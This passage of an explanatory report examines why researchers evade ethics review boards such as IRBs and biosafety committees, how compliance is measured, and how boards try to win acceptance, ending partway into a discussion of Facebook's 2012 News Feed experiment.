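# Why technical researchers evade ethics review and what makes safety oversight accepted

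## Review bodies, workarounds and how compliance is measured

Research oversight means checking scientific and technical work for harm to the people who take part in it, carry it out or live with its results. Universities, funders, conferences and companies do this through committees, offices and forms. Much of the American system goes back to the Tuskegee syphilis study, described in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following hundreds of African American men, with and without syphilis, to record the natural course of the disease. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men until a press report exposed the study in 1972. In 1974 Congress required institutions applying for federal health grants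 for research on people to set up review committees. Rules for genetic engineering came soon afterwards, and artificial intelligence (AI) conferences and companies have set up their own reviews, mostly within the last decade.

Researchers do not always cooperate. Some skip the review, some rush it, and some fill in the form and carry on as before.

### The review bodies

An institutional review board (IRB), which many countries call a research ethics committee, examines research on people. Before a study starts, the board checks whether the risks to participants are as low as they can be and reasonable given the benefits, whether participants are chosen fairly, and whether they will give informed consent. Its powers in the US come from the Common Rule, a regulation that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shares with other federal agencies. Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common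 Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and can later suspend one that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. University officials may stop an approved study, but they may not authorize one without the board's approval. Investigators must also get the board's approval before changing an approved study, unless the change removes an immediate hazard to participants.

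An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews laboratory work with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. At many institutions it also reviews other biological hazards. Its duties come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose April 2024 guidelines require at least five members, two of whom represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. The committee makes its own judgment of how much containment an experiment needs, on a scale that runs up to level 4, and reviews the facilities, procedures and staff training. For most of the riskier classes of experiment, the principal investigator (PI), the scientist who heads the laboratory and is responsible for it, needs approval before starting or changing the work. For one milder class, the PI only has to notify the committee when the work begins.

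A laboratory safety office checks rooms, equipment and habits, such as how people store chemicals, whether the fume hood works and who is wearing goggles. It mostly works by periodic inspection after research has begun, and sends its findings to the PI, who is supposed to fix any faults. Researchers usually do not need the office's permission to start an experiment, so the officers' main recourse against a laboratory that does not comply is to report it to someone more senior. Inspection and committee review overlap in high-containment research, where NIH requires the institution to appoint a biological safety officer who both inspects laboratories and sits on the biosafety committee.

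Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences. At some of the largest, a reviewer who sees an ethical problem in a paper can raise an ethics flag, which sends the paper to people with relevant expertise. They may ask the authors for changes, such as a fuller impact statement (a passage on the work's possible social consequences), and the conference's chairs can reject the paper. By then the authors have finished the experiment and have often posted the results online, so rejection does little more than withhold the conference's endorsement.

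In a release review, an AI company examines a model before offering it to users. Testers look for dangerous capabilities and for ways around the safeguards. The larger developers publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out the capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Reviewers can call for more safeguards, a delay or no release at all. But most of them work for the company, and its executives usually make the final decision, after the company has already spent heavily on the product. An IRB can turn down a plan much more easily, because doing so only delays the investigator by some months.

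These bodies leave jurisdiction gaps, areas of risky work that no review body has the authority or duty to examine. HHS tells IRBs not to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. A board can therefore ask whether the volunteers in a face-recognition study agreed to be photographed, but not what a police force might do with the finished system. Biosafety has also had a gap, because the NIH guidelines apply to recombinant or synthetic genetic material and a laboratory that grows a natural pathogen can fall outside them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August 2026, proposed a replacement policy that would cover biohazards in general, and the agency's summary table, NIH (2026), lists naturally occurring agents of human disease first in the new scope.

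### Kinds of workaround

A workaround is a way of doing research without the scrutiny that a rule was meant to ensure, and some workarounds comply with the letter of the rule. A scientist whose work falls into a gap in the rules is not evading review.

| Workaround | Example | Does it break the letter of the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Not submitting | A psychologist surveys her students and never sends the plan to the IRB. | Yes, if the rule covers the survey |
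| Relabelling | A hospital team calls its experiment "quality improvement", which the IRB does not review. | Depends on whether the label is honest |
| Leaving things out | An applicant describes the interviews and omits the deception at the heart of them. | Yes |
| Departing from the plan | A laboratory switches to a more dangerous strain after approval and tells nobody. | Yes |
| Trying another venue | A sponsor takes a study that one board has criticised to a quicker board. | Usually not |
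| Writing boilerplate | An author pastes the same paragraph on social impact into every paper. | No |

Relabelling a project works because definitions of research depend on purpose. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and an investigator who wants to avoid review is also the person best placed to say what the project was designed to do. Boards also have difficulty detecting departures from the plan because they learn of most changes from the investigator. HHS does require boards to have a procedure for deciding which projects need verification from a source other than the investigator.

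In medicine, trying another venue is called "IRB shopping", which the congressman Bart Stupak described in Medical Device Daily, a trade newsletter, as choosing boards by how quickly and cheaply they approve studies. His committee asked GAO to test the system undercover, and Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, reported the results to Congress. GAO's investigators invented a device to help women heal after surgery, gave it no proven test history, and sent the same study plan to three commercial boards chosen for their light initial paperwork. One board voted unanimously to approve the plan after minor edits and described it in its minutes as "probably very safe". It had not checked the investigators' false claim that regulators had already cleared the device, though a public database showed no such clearance. Another board asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan,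 and an employee later called the plan "junk". The third board voted unanimously to reject it. Three boards are too few to show how common lax review is, and unlike the investigators, most researchers do not forge a medical licence. But a sponsor who shops around needs approval from only one board.

Boilerplate is the clearest example of paper compliance, which means producing the required form, statement or signature without changing the work it describes. In substantive compliance, the research or product changes in the way the rule intended. DuBois, Chibnall and Gibbs (2015) give the example of informed consent in *Compliance Disengagement in Research*. Investigators should explain the study, make sure the person understands it and discuss it again over time, but some talk of "consenting someone" when they mean getting a signature.

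### Procedural justice and decoupling

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents, and about half of them again a year later. People who regarded the police and courts as legitimate were more likely to report obeying the law, and fear of being caught made less difference. Their view of legitimacy depended heavily on how officials had treated them, even when the decision had gone against them. Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how a decision is made, which includes whether people get a hearing, consistent treatment, reasons and respect. The Common Rule requires a little of this, since a board that refuses a study must give its reasons in writing and let the investigator reply.

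If Tyler is right, researchers who find a committee arbitrary will go around it. DuBois and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that some do bypass the system when its demands look unjust. They also cite a survey of 1,324 people, mostly PIs, in which a common complaint was that regulation punished everyone for the mistakes of a few. But because most scientists face the same burdens and pressures and still behave with integrity, they suspect that many of those who do not comply have talked themselves into it with self-serving excuses. In 40 cases of research misconduct that DuBois's group had examined earlier, self-centred thinking was the most common feature, present in 48%, though misconduct is a different offence from evading a committee. The disagreement matters in practice because committees should change if unfairness causes evasion, but treating researchers better will not reduce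 evasion if unfairness is only an excuse. Researchers would complain in either case, so complaints alone cannot show which explanation is right.

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan proposed the theory of decoupling in a 1977 article, "Institutionalized Organizations". An organisation needs the confidence of funders, regulators and the public, so it adopts the offices and procedures they expect. Those procedures often get in the way of the daily work. Managers can escape the conflict by keeping the two apart. They maintain the procedures, avoid looking closely at the work, and assume that everyone is acting in good faith. Nobody has to lie for this to happen. American institutions have a direct incentive to do this. DuBois and colleagues note that federal sentencing guidelines reduce the penalties for institutions with an effective compliance programme, which includes training.

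Regulators can also decouple formal compliance from actual oversight. Before HHS funds research on people, the institution must promise in writing to follow the rules and name the IRB it will use. Kutz's investigators filed this assurance for a fictitious company with a fictitious IRB, and HHS approved it. Officials explained that they did not check whether the information in these applications was true.

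### Ways of measuring compliance

Asking researchers is the cheapest way to measure compliance, and anonymous surveys of scientists' misbehaviour have drawn many admissions. But they miss people who lie, don't answer, or never realised that a rule applied to them. DuBois and colleagues took a less direct approach. They asked 300 researchers and trainees with NIH funding how far they agreed with statements such as "Everybody has conflicts of interest, it's no big deal", and included items to detect people who were presenting themselves too favourably. The scores were consistent and correlated strongly with a general measure of moral disengagement (0.75). Their correlation with a test of professional decision-making in research was weaker (−0.36), which means that the two shared about 13% of their variation. The questionnaire can identify people who are inclined to excuse misconduct, but it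 doesn't show how many of them have committed it.

Inspection records of laboratories or review boards provide an outsider's account instead of the researcher's, but they cover only what inspectors visit and can recognise. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees IRBs, averaged seven inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, covering under 1% of the boards it oversees, according to GAO. The Food and Drug Administration averaged 133 a year. OHRP officials said that recent routine visits had found no major systemic problems, but GAO replied that this might be because there were so few visits. The data used to choose which boards to inspect were also poor. GAO found that 96 organisations had reported identical workloads for every board they ran, including one that had entered the combined workload of its eight boards for each of them.

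Comparing documents over time can show whether review changed anything on paper. A researcher might check an approved plan against the published article, or one version of a company's safety framework against the next. IRBs must keep proposals, consent forms and minutes for at least three years, but for federal inspectors rather than the public. The draft NIH policy would have biosafety committees post their minutes online for at least five years. The method misses whatever people never write down, such as a risky study that a scientist dropped because the committee would have asked about it. It also can't show whether new wording reflects a change in practice or only compliance on paper.

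Ethnographers spend months watching a laboratory or a committee at work, so they can see what the files leave out, such as a student filling in a form for the professor or a joke about the safety training. But ethnography covers only a handful of places, usually ones willing to let an observer in, and people may behave better while the observer is there. Kutz's undercover test avoids that last problem because the boards did not know they were being watched, but it measured the reviewers' diligence, not how real applicants behave after approval.

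### Acceptance, compliance and protection

Oversight can be judged by whether researchers accept it, whether they follow it and whether it prevents harm, but success on one of these measures is weak evidence of success on the others. A flame-resistant coat gives the same protection to a technician who resents wearing it as to one who approves of it. A review board can follow every federal procedure and still pass a dangerous study.

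Companies may even seek out a weak review board. Kutz's investigators advertised a fake IRB, whose only office was a mailbox, with the promise "Fast Approval!". Five real companies enquired, and a sixth submitted documents asking the board to let one of its clinics join an ongoing human trial that involved invasive surgery. Because the trial was privately funded and involved no product regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, the fake board could have approved the request without registering with any federal agency.

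Protection is the hardest of the three to measure. GAO found in 2023 that the two agencies responsible for IRBs check whether boards follow the regulations but had not assessed how well the boards protect people, although the HHS inspector general had called for work on performance measures in 1998. No validated measure exists, and a trial may go well because of the sponsor, the investigator or the nursing staff rather than the board. HHS and other agencies considered a central database of the medical harms that participants suffer, but dropped the idea after commenters doubted that such varied reports would support general conclusions. HHS agreed with GAO that it should look for better approaches and turned to its advisory committee on human research protections, which approved a recommendation in October 2023 (SACHRP 2023).

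In the meantime, experts have proposed substitute measures. Surveys of investigators would mostly measure whether they accept review. Surveys of participants would show whether people feel safe, but people can feel safe while being harmed, as the Tuskegee men may well have for years. Mock study plans with known flaws come closer to measuring protection because they test whether a board notices a danger, but they don't test what happens after approval.

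## Institutional review boards and the researchers who work around them

### How medical rules came to cover interviews

Social scientists have distrusted IRBs since officials first proposed them in the 1960s. In 1966 the sociologist Gresham Sykes reported fears that university committees would interpret the rules too strictly, not understand specialised research, and might become "a mere rubber stamp". The historian Schrag (2011) quotes Sykes in *The case against ethics review in the social sciences* and finds that later complaints are largely the same. He adds that medical and psychological researchers had important roles in designing the American system, but scholars in the other social sciences and the humanities did not.

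The federal rules required IRB approval only for research that federal agencies supported. But a university that took federal money also had to promise to protect the participants in all its research, whoever paid for it, and most universities kept the promise by sending everything to the IRB. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which defends academic freedom, gave several reasons in *Research on Human Subjects* (2006): the regulations were vague about what other arrangement would be acceptable, and administrators feared lawsuits. A university that wanted lighter rules for some studies would also have had to argue that IRB review was not morally necessary for the others. According to Schrag, universities tightened their controls on every discipline after harsh government enforcement actions in the 1990s.

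In *Ethnographers' Experiences of Institutional Ethics Oversight*, the anthropologist Wynn (2011) recalls leaving for fieldwork in Egypt as a Princeton doctoral student in the mid-1990s without applying to the IRB. As far as she knew, this was normal in her department. By the time she came back, students there were getting approval before starting fieldwork. For a long time afterwards, she felt furtive about her research and wondered whether anyone would accuse her of misconduct.

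The AAUP collected examples of IRB decisions that scholars objected to. One IRB told a linguist studying a tribe with no written language to have the people read and sign a consent form. Another spent many months considering the risks of an economist's study of how college seniors place bets. In medicine, an observational study of substance abuse treatment needed approval from nine boards, which took nearly 18 months and 17% of the research budget. The boards demanded many changes to the wording and layout of the forms, and each board had to approve the others' changes. The researchers said that the protocol ended up substantially the same and that the participants were no better protected.

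Critics also doubted that board members knew enough to judge the work. Schrag describes the case of Scott Atran, who wanted to interview failed suicide bombers about their motives. The chair of the board that blocked him was an expert in how window tinting and defoggers affect drivers. The board objected that prisoners cannot freely consent and that the interviews might lead to the arrest of other terrorists. The worry about prisoners is serious, and Atran recognised the ethical difficulties, but he thought the board gave too little weight to preventing future bombings. Boards also disagree with each other. Schrag reports that 18 committee chairs gave very different responses to the same proposal.

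Critics choose such cases because they are bad, so the cases don't show what usually happens. To find out, Wynn surveyed ethnographers online, most of them anthropologists in English-speaking countries, and received 315 responses. About three-quarters said the committee had recommended no significant changes to the last project they submitted. Among the 20% who had to make major changes, 52% thought the changes made the research worse and 12% thought they improved it. Only 8% of this group believed the changes would protect the people being studied, while 32% believed the changes would harm those people.

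Schrag quotes those last two figures as evidence of discontent without explaining that they come from the fifth of respondents who had to make major changes, probably fewer than 65 people. Across the whole sample, 56% agreed that review generally protects participants, and half disagreed that it was an unwarranted intrusion on the researcher's autonomy. Wynn recruited through mailing lists and her own acquaintances, and warns that people with memorable experiences of ethics committees may have been more likely to answer.

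### How common evasion is

The best-known figures come from a 2002 mail survey of NIH-funded scientists by Brian Martinson, of the HealthPartners Research Foundation in Minneapolis, and two colleagues at the University of Minnesota. They published the main results in Nature in 2005 as "Scientists Behaving Badly". A later paper, *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research have ...* (2007), reports that 1,479 of 4,160 early-career scientists and 1,768 of 3,600 mid-career scientists replied. The adjusted response rates were 43% and 52%.

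*Naughty Scientists* (Dagani, 2005) reported that 0.3% of respondents to the questionnaire, about 10 people, admitted ignoring major requirements of the rules on human subjects in the previous three years. Another 7.6%, about 250 people, admitted circumventing "certain minor aspects" of those requirements. University compliance officers had judged both kinds of behaviour serious enough that an institution would probably punish them.

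The higher figure is hard to interpret. S. Gaylen Bradley of Penn State's medical college pointed out in *Scientists Behaving Badly*, a letter in ASM News about the Nature article, that the boundaries between exempt studies, those that get a quick review and those that need a full one are not well defined. An investigator and the head of an IRB may therefore disagree about what is minor, especially in surveys and other noninvasive studies. The 250 may include both people who skipped a signature on a form and people who kept a whole study from the board. An NIH ethics committee that prepared the discussion cases in *Ethical Ambiguities* (2006) concluded after heated debate that many of the behaviours on Martinson's list fell into a grey area. It also noted that Martinson's group had not published its questions or the accompanying instructions.

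Other weaknesses probably make the figures too low. Dagani suggests that the worst offenders may have been reluctant to take part despite the promise of anonymity, and more than half of the early-career scientists did not reply. The percentages are also of all respondents, including those who work only with cells or animals and have no human-subjects rules to break. The rate of evasion must be higher among scientists who deal with an IRB, though the published totals do not show by how much. It seems safe to conclude that, among NIH-funded scientists in 2002, open defiance was rare but small departures from the rules were fairly common.

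Surveys in countries with newer review systems have produced far higher figures. *Questionable research practices of medical and dental faculty in Pakistan* (2024) surveyed 654 people, of whom 61% said they had run a study on human subjects without ethics approval more than once and another 30% said they had done so once. *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University* (2025) surveyed 244 academics at one university in Ethiopia, and 17.2% reported failing to obtain proper informed consent. The Pakistani survey covered whole careers, whereas Martinson's covered three years, and some of the older respondents may have started work when their institutions had no ethics committee. Even so, nine in ten respondents admitted to running a study without approval, which makes the practice closer to a local norm than to deviance.

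None of these surveys counts researchers who avoid a committee by changing their plans. In 2019, Scott, Chalmers and colleagues surveyed Australian health researchers and ethics committee members for *The ethics approval took 20 months on a trial*. They received 514 responses. Of those to whom the question applied, 43% had altered a project because they expected trouble getting approval, and 25% had abandoned one. Aggrieved people may be over-represented, since only 21% of researchers and at most 24% of committee members responded. In the comments, one researcher described dropping a measure of suicide and using only a measure of depression. Others ran a study at one hospital when several were willing to take part, or left out children, pregnant women, people with disabilities or Indigenous Australians.

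Some of these researchers said explicitly that they had redesigned the project to be "low or negligible risk" to avoid full review. They broke no rule, and a few of the projects may have become safer. A study that collects no names, for example, cannot leak them. Other redesigns harmed the people they excluded, because doctors will know less about how a treatment works for them. The committee sees only the revised application, so it cannot tell that its reputation has changed the research.

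### "The IRB Paradox"

The psychologists Patricia Keith-Spiegel and Gerald Koocher gave the best-known explanation for evasion in *The IRB paradox* (2005). They argued that boards too zealous in protecting participants may encourage misconduct, because investigators who feel unjustly treated will deceive them, and that boards will rarely detect the deception. If they are right, a strict board can leave participants less safe than a moderate one, because researchers hide some of their work from it.

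The article describes several researchers who deceived or avoided their IRBs. One, who thought her IRB unresponsive and arrogant, collected most of her data as class assignments and homework. When she found something interesting, she asked the IRB for permission to use existing data. Another wrote elaborate protocols designed to bore the reviewers, and distorted or omitted whatever they might object to. A third thought the consent requirements too strict and stopped applying, taking the chance that someone would notice when he published. *Over regulating can put subjects at risk* (2006), a trade article based on an interview with Keith-Spiegel, retells these three accounts. *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006), based on an interview with Koocher, adds an investigator who routinely began collecting data before approval arrived. It also describes one who, after losing two appeals,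 submitted a paper with invented data and reported that his procedures conformed to the IRB's requirements.

The last case is fraud, and a slow or rude committee could hardly excuse it. The first is more typical of workarounds because each step looks legitimate. Teachers can set homework, and boards can approve the use of existing data. But the students took part in research without knowing it, and they could not easily have refused the work because their grades depended on it.

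Keith-Spiegel said she became interested after hearing such stories about social and behavioural researchers. Koocher said other stories came from investigators who had received an anonymous questionnaire and telephoned to say more. The two psychologists adapted at least some of the accounts for publication. Their catalogue is good evidence that these methods exist, but the people who called had a grievance and wanted to explain it. Researchers who deceive a fair and efficient board to save a month have less reason to call. The catalogue will therefore contain many accounts of unfair boards whether or not unfairness causes deceit.

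### Testing the claim that unfairness causes evasion

In 2006, Keith-Spiegel, Koocher and Barbara Tabachnick published a larger study, "What Scientists Want from Their Research Ethics Committee". They asked 886 experienced biomedical, social and behavioural scientists across the US to rate the importance of 45 descriptions of what an IRB might do or be like. Fair and respectful treatment ranked at the top. Protecting research participants ranked seventh, which Keith-Spiegel called "absolutely fascinating" in *Over regulating can put subjects at risk*. The result fits the theory of procedural justice, but the study measured what scientists value in a board, not what they do when they don't get it. Ranking protection seventh out of 45 also does not suggest indifference to participants. Many of the scientists may have taken protection for granted as the purpose of a board, and used their ratings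 to say how they wanted boards to provide it.

An experiment by Keith-Spiegel came closer to testing the claim. According to a summary of her research grant on the funding database Grantome, she predicted that people would judge an investigator's misconduct less serious, and feel more sympathy for him, if an IRB had treated him unjustly. Researchers read a story about an investigator who responded to a board's rejection of his proposal with some form of scientific misconduct. The board's fairness varied between versions of the story. Those who thought the board unfair were much more sympathetic to him, though they still disagreed with what he did. Because the experimenters controlled the board's behaviour, the unfairness probably caused the sympathy. But the experiment did not test whether unfair treatment leads researchers to commit misconduct themselves.

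In *Scientists' perceptions of organizational justice and self-reported misbehaviors* (2006), Martinson's group used their 2002 survey of scientists to examine perceptions of procedural injustice and of distributive injustice, meaning rewards that do not match a person's efforts. Scientists who perceived either kind were more likely to report their own misbehaviour.

*The importance of organizational justice in ensuring research integrity* (2010) describes the group's next survey. In 2006 and 2007 the group sent it to 5,000 randomly selected faculty members in biomedical and social science departments at 50 leading American research universities. Those who felt fairly treated reported more "ideal" behaviour and less misbehaviour and misconduct than those who felt unfairly treated. The link between perceived unfairness and misbehaviour depended partly on whether respondents were also overcommitted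 to their work. The random sample makes this better evidence than the catalogue of anecdotes. Yet the unfairness could come from a department, the university or a regulator, and the misbehaviour included much besides evading an IRB. For example, a scientist who kept poor records after becoming angry about a promotion would fit the pattern even if they had never dealt with an IRB.

Even if the questions matched the theory perfectly, the direction of cause would remain uncertain. Unfair treatment may lead people to break rules, but people who have broken rules also have a motive to remember the rule-makers as unfair. Frankness may also contribute to the correlation, since a person willing to admit misconduct in an anonymous questionnaire may be equally willing to criticise an employer.

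A third trait could also produce both answers. A cynic, for instance, is likely to think badly of institutions and feel little obligation to obey them. DuBois and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between cynicism and compliance disengagement, their term for the habit of excusing oneself from research rules. Suppose, for illustration, that cynicism also correlated at −0.5 with perceived fairness. Cynicism alone would then produce a correlation of about −0.26 (0.51 × −0.5) between perceived fairness and disengagement, even if neither affected the other.

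A university could settle much of this with an experiment. It could randomly assign half of its applicants to receive a personal explanation and a chance to reply whenever the IRB turned them down or demanded changes, and treat the other half as it does now. Auditors who did not know which group an investigator was in would later compare the approved plans with what the investigator did in the laboratory or the field. The auditing would cost money, but it would measure conduct rather than opinions.

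### Self-centred thinking

DuBois and colleagues put the main responsibility on the investigator. They accept that rules can be burdensome, but they find the usual explanations for noncompliance incomplete. They ask why an overloaded investigator put compliance last, and why one who did not know the rules did not look them up, as he would have done with a technical problem. They suspect that many of these people make self-serving excuses, because two of the authors had spent three years giving remedial training to investigators referred by their institutions for noncompliance. They argue that distorting the facts in this way lets a person break rules and still feel decent.

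Their questionnaire covers four such distortions: assuming the worst ("Consent forms don't protect participants because no one reads them anyway"), blaming others, playing down the harm, and thinking only of one's own needs ("I know which corners I can cut to meet a deadline"). The group had earlier listed ten features of the working environment that might lead professionals into wrongdoing, including financial rewards, ambiguous norms and a lack of oversight. Few of these stood out in the group's 40 misconduct cases, in which self-centred thinking was more common.

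Those case records are a doubtful guide to causes, however. An inquiry into misconduct has to establish what one person did, so it may well record that person's excuses in more detail than the failings of the department or the IRB. On the questionnaire, someone who has watched patients sign forms unread, and says so, gets the same score on that item as someone looking for an excuse. The scale therefore scores some criticism of the system as distorted thinking, so it is poorly suited to deciding whether the system or the researcher is at fault. It too relies on self-reports, so DuBois's correlations leave the direction of cause as uncertain as Martinson's do.

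Ordinary researchers, not just those of bad character, apparently make these excuses at every stage of their careers. Scores on the questionnaire had almost no relation to narcissism (a correlation of 0.10, which was not statistically significant), and trainees scored about the same as independent investigators. The two explanations are compatible, because an unfair board gives an investigator something to blame. If so, better treatment would remove one excuse but not the deadlines and grants that make excuses useful.

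DuBois and colleagues concede that few courses in research ethics have shown any positive outcome, even though training should help if distorted thinking is the cause. They think the courses may have been measured against the wrong tests. In Martinson's 2002 data, early-career scientists who had received ethics training reported more problematic data handling. Those mentored in ethics and research reported less of it, while those mentored in financial issues and professional survival reported more. Training may have taught some scientists to recognise and report their own faults. Alternatively, young scientists may learn from their supervisors' behaviour and treat the course as another requirement.

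### Boards that open their doors

Some boards have tried to win researchers over. For *From anonymity to "open doors"*, Klitzman (2012) contacted 60 American IRBs, choosing every fourth institution on a list of the 240 with the most NIH funding. He interviewed 46 people, including leaders at 34 of the institutions as well as other board members and administrators. Many knew that researchers saw boards as obstructive, but they differed in how much this bothered them and what they did about it.

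The more active boards changed how they dealt with researchers before a formal decision. One chair telephoned newly arrived investigators to offer to explain the process in person, and invited researchers with unfamiliar methods to teach the board about them. Another board held clinics where investigators could discuss a study with a few members before submitting it. An interviewee said that these clinics produced better protocols and encouraged people who had held back for fear of rejection. One director removed 12 long-serving members, most of whom did not want to speak to investigators before meetings. One administrator recalled investigators complaining that she no longer had an open door when her IRB had a receptionist.

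Meeting applicants also appears to restrain how board members talk about them. One interviewee admitted that it was easy to be blunt about an applicant nobody in the room had met, and that members moderated their language after meeting the person, even when the decision was the same. But this contact takes time, and one chair who did a lot of it spent far more hours on it than his institution paid for. Researchers also did not always take up the offer, and at several institutions they did not come to board meetings they were invited to.

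Koocher's *How IRBs can improve investigators' opinion* (2006) similarly advises boards to publish how long reviews take and how many proposals fail, bring in outside experts, and let investigators ask for a decision to be reconsidered. His own experience shows how reconsideration can help. When he planned a study of therapy for families who had lost a child, an IRB told him to warn parents that he would have to report any child abuse. Koocher argued that the warning could itself hurt grieving parents, that abuse was very unlikely in a group of 120 families, and that the board did not require the warning in comparable medical studies. The board withdrew the demand. If Koocher judged the risk correctly, the chance to reply helped the participants as well as the investigator.

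Klitzman's study cannot show whether a board reduces evasion by being accessible to researchers, because he interviewed people who run and serve on boards, not the researchers who deal with them, and did not compare rates of violations. A chair who has spent years on outreach will naturally hope that it has worked. In the most telling incident from his interviews, a couple of investigators had changed a study without permission, and their IRB found out only when the protocol came up for renewal. The chair responded with a "Tip of the Week" email reminding everyone of the rule. The revised Common Rule no longer requires periodic renewal for most low-risk studies, which saves a good deal of work but also removes the kind of check that revealed this change.

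### Wider exemptions and single boards

The AAUP wanted the government to exempt much low-risk research from IRB review. It proposed an exemption by method, covering any study of autonomous adults that relied entirely on surveys, interviews or observation in public places. Investigators would not have to ask a board to confirm that they were exempt. The AAUP rejected the popular proposal to exempt the social sciences as a whole, citing Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, in which participants followed orders to give what they believed were painful shocks. That proposal would also have left medical studies under review even if they consisted only of questionnaires.

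The revised Common Rule excludes oral history, journalism and biography from its definition of research when they focus on the specific people being interviewed. It also exempts most surveys and interviews with adults, though a board may still have to check the privacy arrangements if answers are sensitive and could be traced to individuals. Part of the effect on compliance comes from redefining what needs review. A historian who recorded interviews without approval in 2010 may have broken her university's rules, but the same conduct now may break none.

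Exemptions still depend on someone deciding what is harmless, and researchers and committee members disagree about that. Scott and colleagues asked their Australian respondents which of a set of imaginary studies should need ethics review. In two examples, 84% and 85% would exempt a study that asked professionals for opinions in their own field. Respondents split almost evenly over research that gives participants only the treatment they would receive anyway. Committee members were 26% more likely than researchers to require review, which may be because they have experience of problems that researchers never see, or because they are attached to the job.

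An exemption also depends on what the investigator says about the study. The University of Pittsburgh exempted the biologist Gerald Schatten's research from full review based on information he provided, and the project turned out to be connected with Hwang Woo-suk's discredited stem cell work in South Korea. A full review would have given more people a chance to ask questions, though it might not have uncovered the fraud.

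The government has tried to reduce the burden on studies at several sites by requiring a single board to review the research. In 2016 NIH announced this policy for most of the multisite research it funds, and the policy took effect in January 2018. A similar requirement followed in the Common Rule. In a case such as the substance-abuse study with nine approvals, one IRB would now decide and the other institutions would rely on its decision. By March 2023 more than 1,080 organisations had signed a standard agreement for this purpose.

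Single IRB review had disappointed many of the people running it. Green, Goodman and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*, report on a March 2022 workshop attended by 63 people from 47 institutions and agencies, besides the organisers. Most institutions that had handed over the review still asked researchers for a separate submission. This was partly justified, because a hospital remains responsible for research on its premises and has to check matters like staff, pharmacy and radiation safety. But some institutions went through all the regulatory criteria again, which defeated the purpose of having a single review.

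The policy also moved work from boards to researchers. The lead investigator's team often had to relay messages between the reviewing board and every site without the training or money to do it well. Most institutions could approve a low-risk study in less than two weeks, so arranging for a single board could take more effort than seeking approval from each site separately. Discipline became more complicated too. The reviewing board can act against a study, but only the home institution has authority over the investigator, and the two may disagree about whether a violation was serious.

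The workshop's participants were invited and mostly ran or regulated review programmes, so they knew the difficulties well but were not a neutral sample. They recommended a rigorous study of when single review saves effort, which suggests that the government had made the policy nearly universal before anyone had established this. Single review could reduce evasion or increase it. With fewer approvals to obtain, investigators have less to resent and less to hide, and they can no longer play one site's board against another. But if the one board misses a danger, no other board is required to look for it.

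### Whether IRBs prevent harm

One argument for IRBs is that, as DuBois and colleagues point out, most research regulations followed failures by researchers to regulate themselves. Their argument about self-serving bias also supports outside review, because investigators who want a study to succeed may underestimate its risks without realising it, and a committee that does not share their ambitions is better placed to notice. Rules can also help honest researchers with difficult choices, such as how to balance access to tissue samples against respect for the people who gave them. Most complaints about IRBs concern delay, ignorance or excess, and do not refute these arguments. Even the AAUP thought it arguable that IRBs had protected people in dangerous medical research and had taught institutions that research raises moral questions.

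Defenders of ethics review also point to its record. Schrag quotes Jeffrey Botkin, a member of the federal advisory committee on human research protections, who in 2008 contrasted the medical abuses of the 1960s with the absence of widespread, serious abuse under the present system. Botkin concluded that oversight had succeeded. For social science, Schrag compares this reasoning to crediting a rock with keeping tigers out of an American town, since nobody had shown systematic abuse in those fields before review began. Stuart Plattner, who handled human-subjects questions at the National Science Foundation from 1993 to 2006, said he never learned of a case in which anthropological research had harmed a respondent. His testimony is useful but limited, because an injured villager in another country probably would not have known that his office existed.

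Social research does sometimes harm people, and the harm may come from events that a review board cannot foresee. While studying the hidden economy of a Chicago housing project, the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh shared some of his notes with two powerful residents, who used them to extort more money from their neighbours. A board could have required strict confidentiality in advance, but it would not have been present when he decided to share the notes. In medical trials, by contrast, many of the risks, such as the dose of a drug or the withholding of an effective treatment, are written into the plan that the board reads.

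There is hardly any evidence on how much harm IRBs prevent. In 2006 the AAUP knew of no empirical research on the system's benefits, and in 2023 GAO found that the responsible federal agencies had still not assessed how well boards protect people. By 2006, 164 institutions, including Harvard, Princeton and Berkeley, had declined to promise to apply the federal regulations to research without federal funding. If some had dropped IRB review for those studies, researchers could have compared injuries and complaints there with those at universities that kept it. The AAUP did not know what the 164 institutions had done instead and asked for someone to find out, but it had the impression that many still sent everything to the IRB.

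## Three computing experiments that ethics review did not stop

A computer scientist can experiment on thousands of people without meeting them or learning their names. Officials wrote the rules for review boards with patients and interviewees in mind, and the rules often fit such work badly. In three well-known cases, researchers experimented on people who did not know they were taking part. Ethics committees considered all three projects, though not always before they began, and stopped none of them.

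### Facebook's News Feed experiment

From January 11 to 18, 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts on the site, for 689,003 people to test whether moods spread without direct contact. Some saw fewer posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out of the feed on a given viewing, although it stayed visible on the friend's own page. For comparison groups, Facebook omitted a similar share of posts at random.

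Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in June 2014 in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), with Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University and Jamie Guillory, who had been Hancock's graduate student during the experiment. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words, about one fewer per thousand, and slightly more negative ones. The average effect was tiny, but it doesn't show what happened to users who were already depressed.

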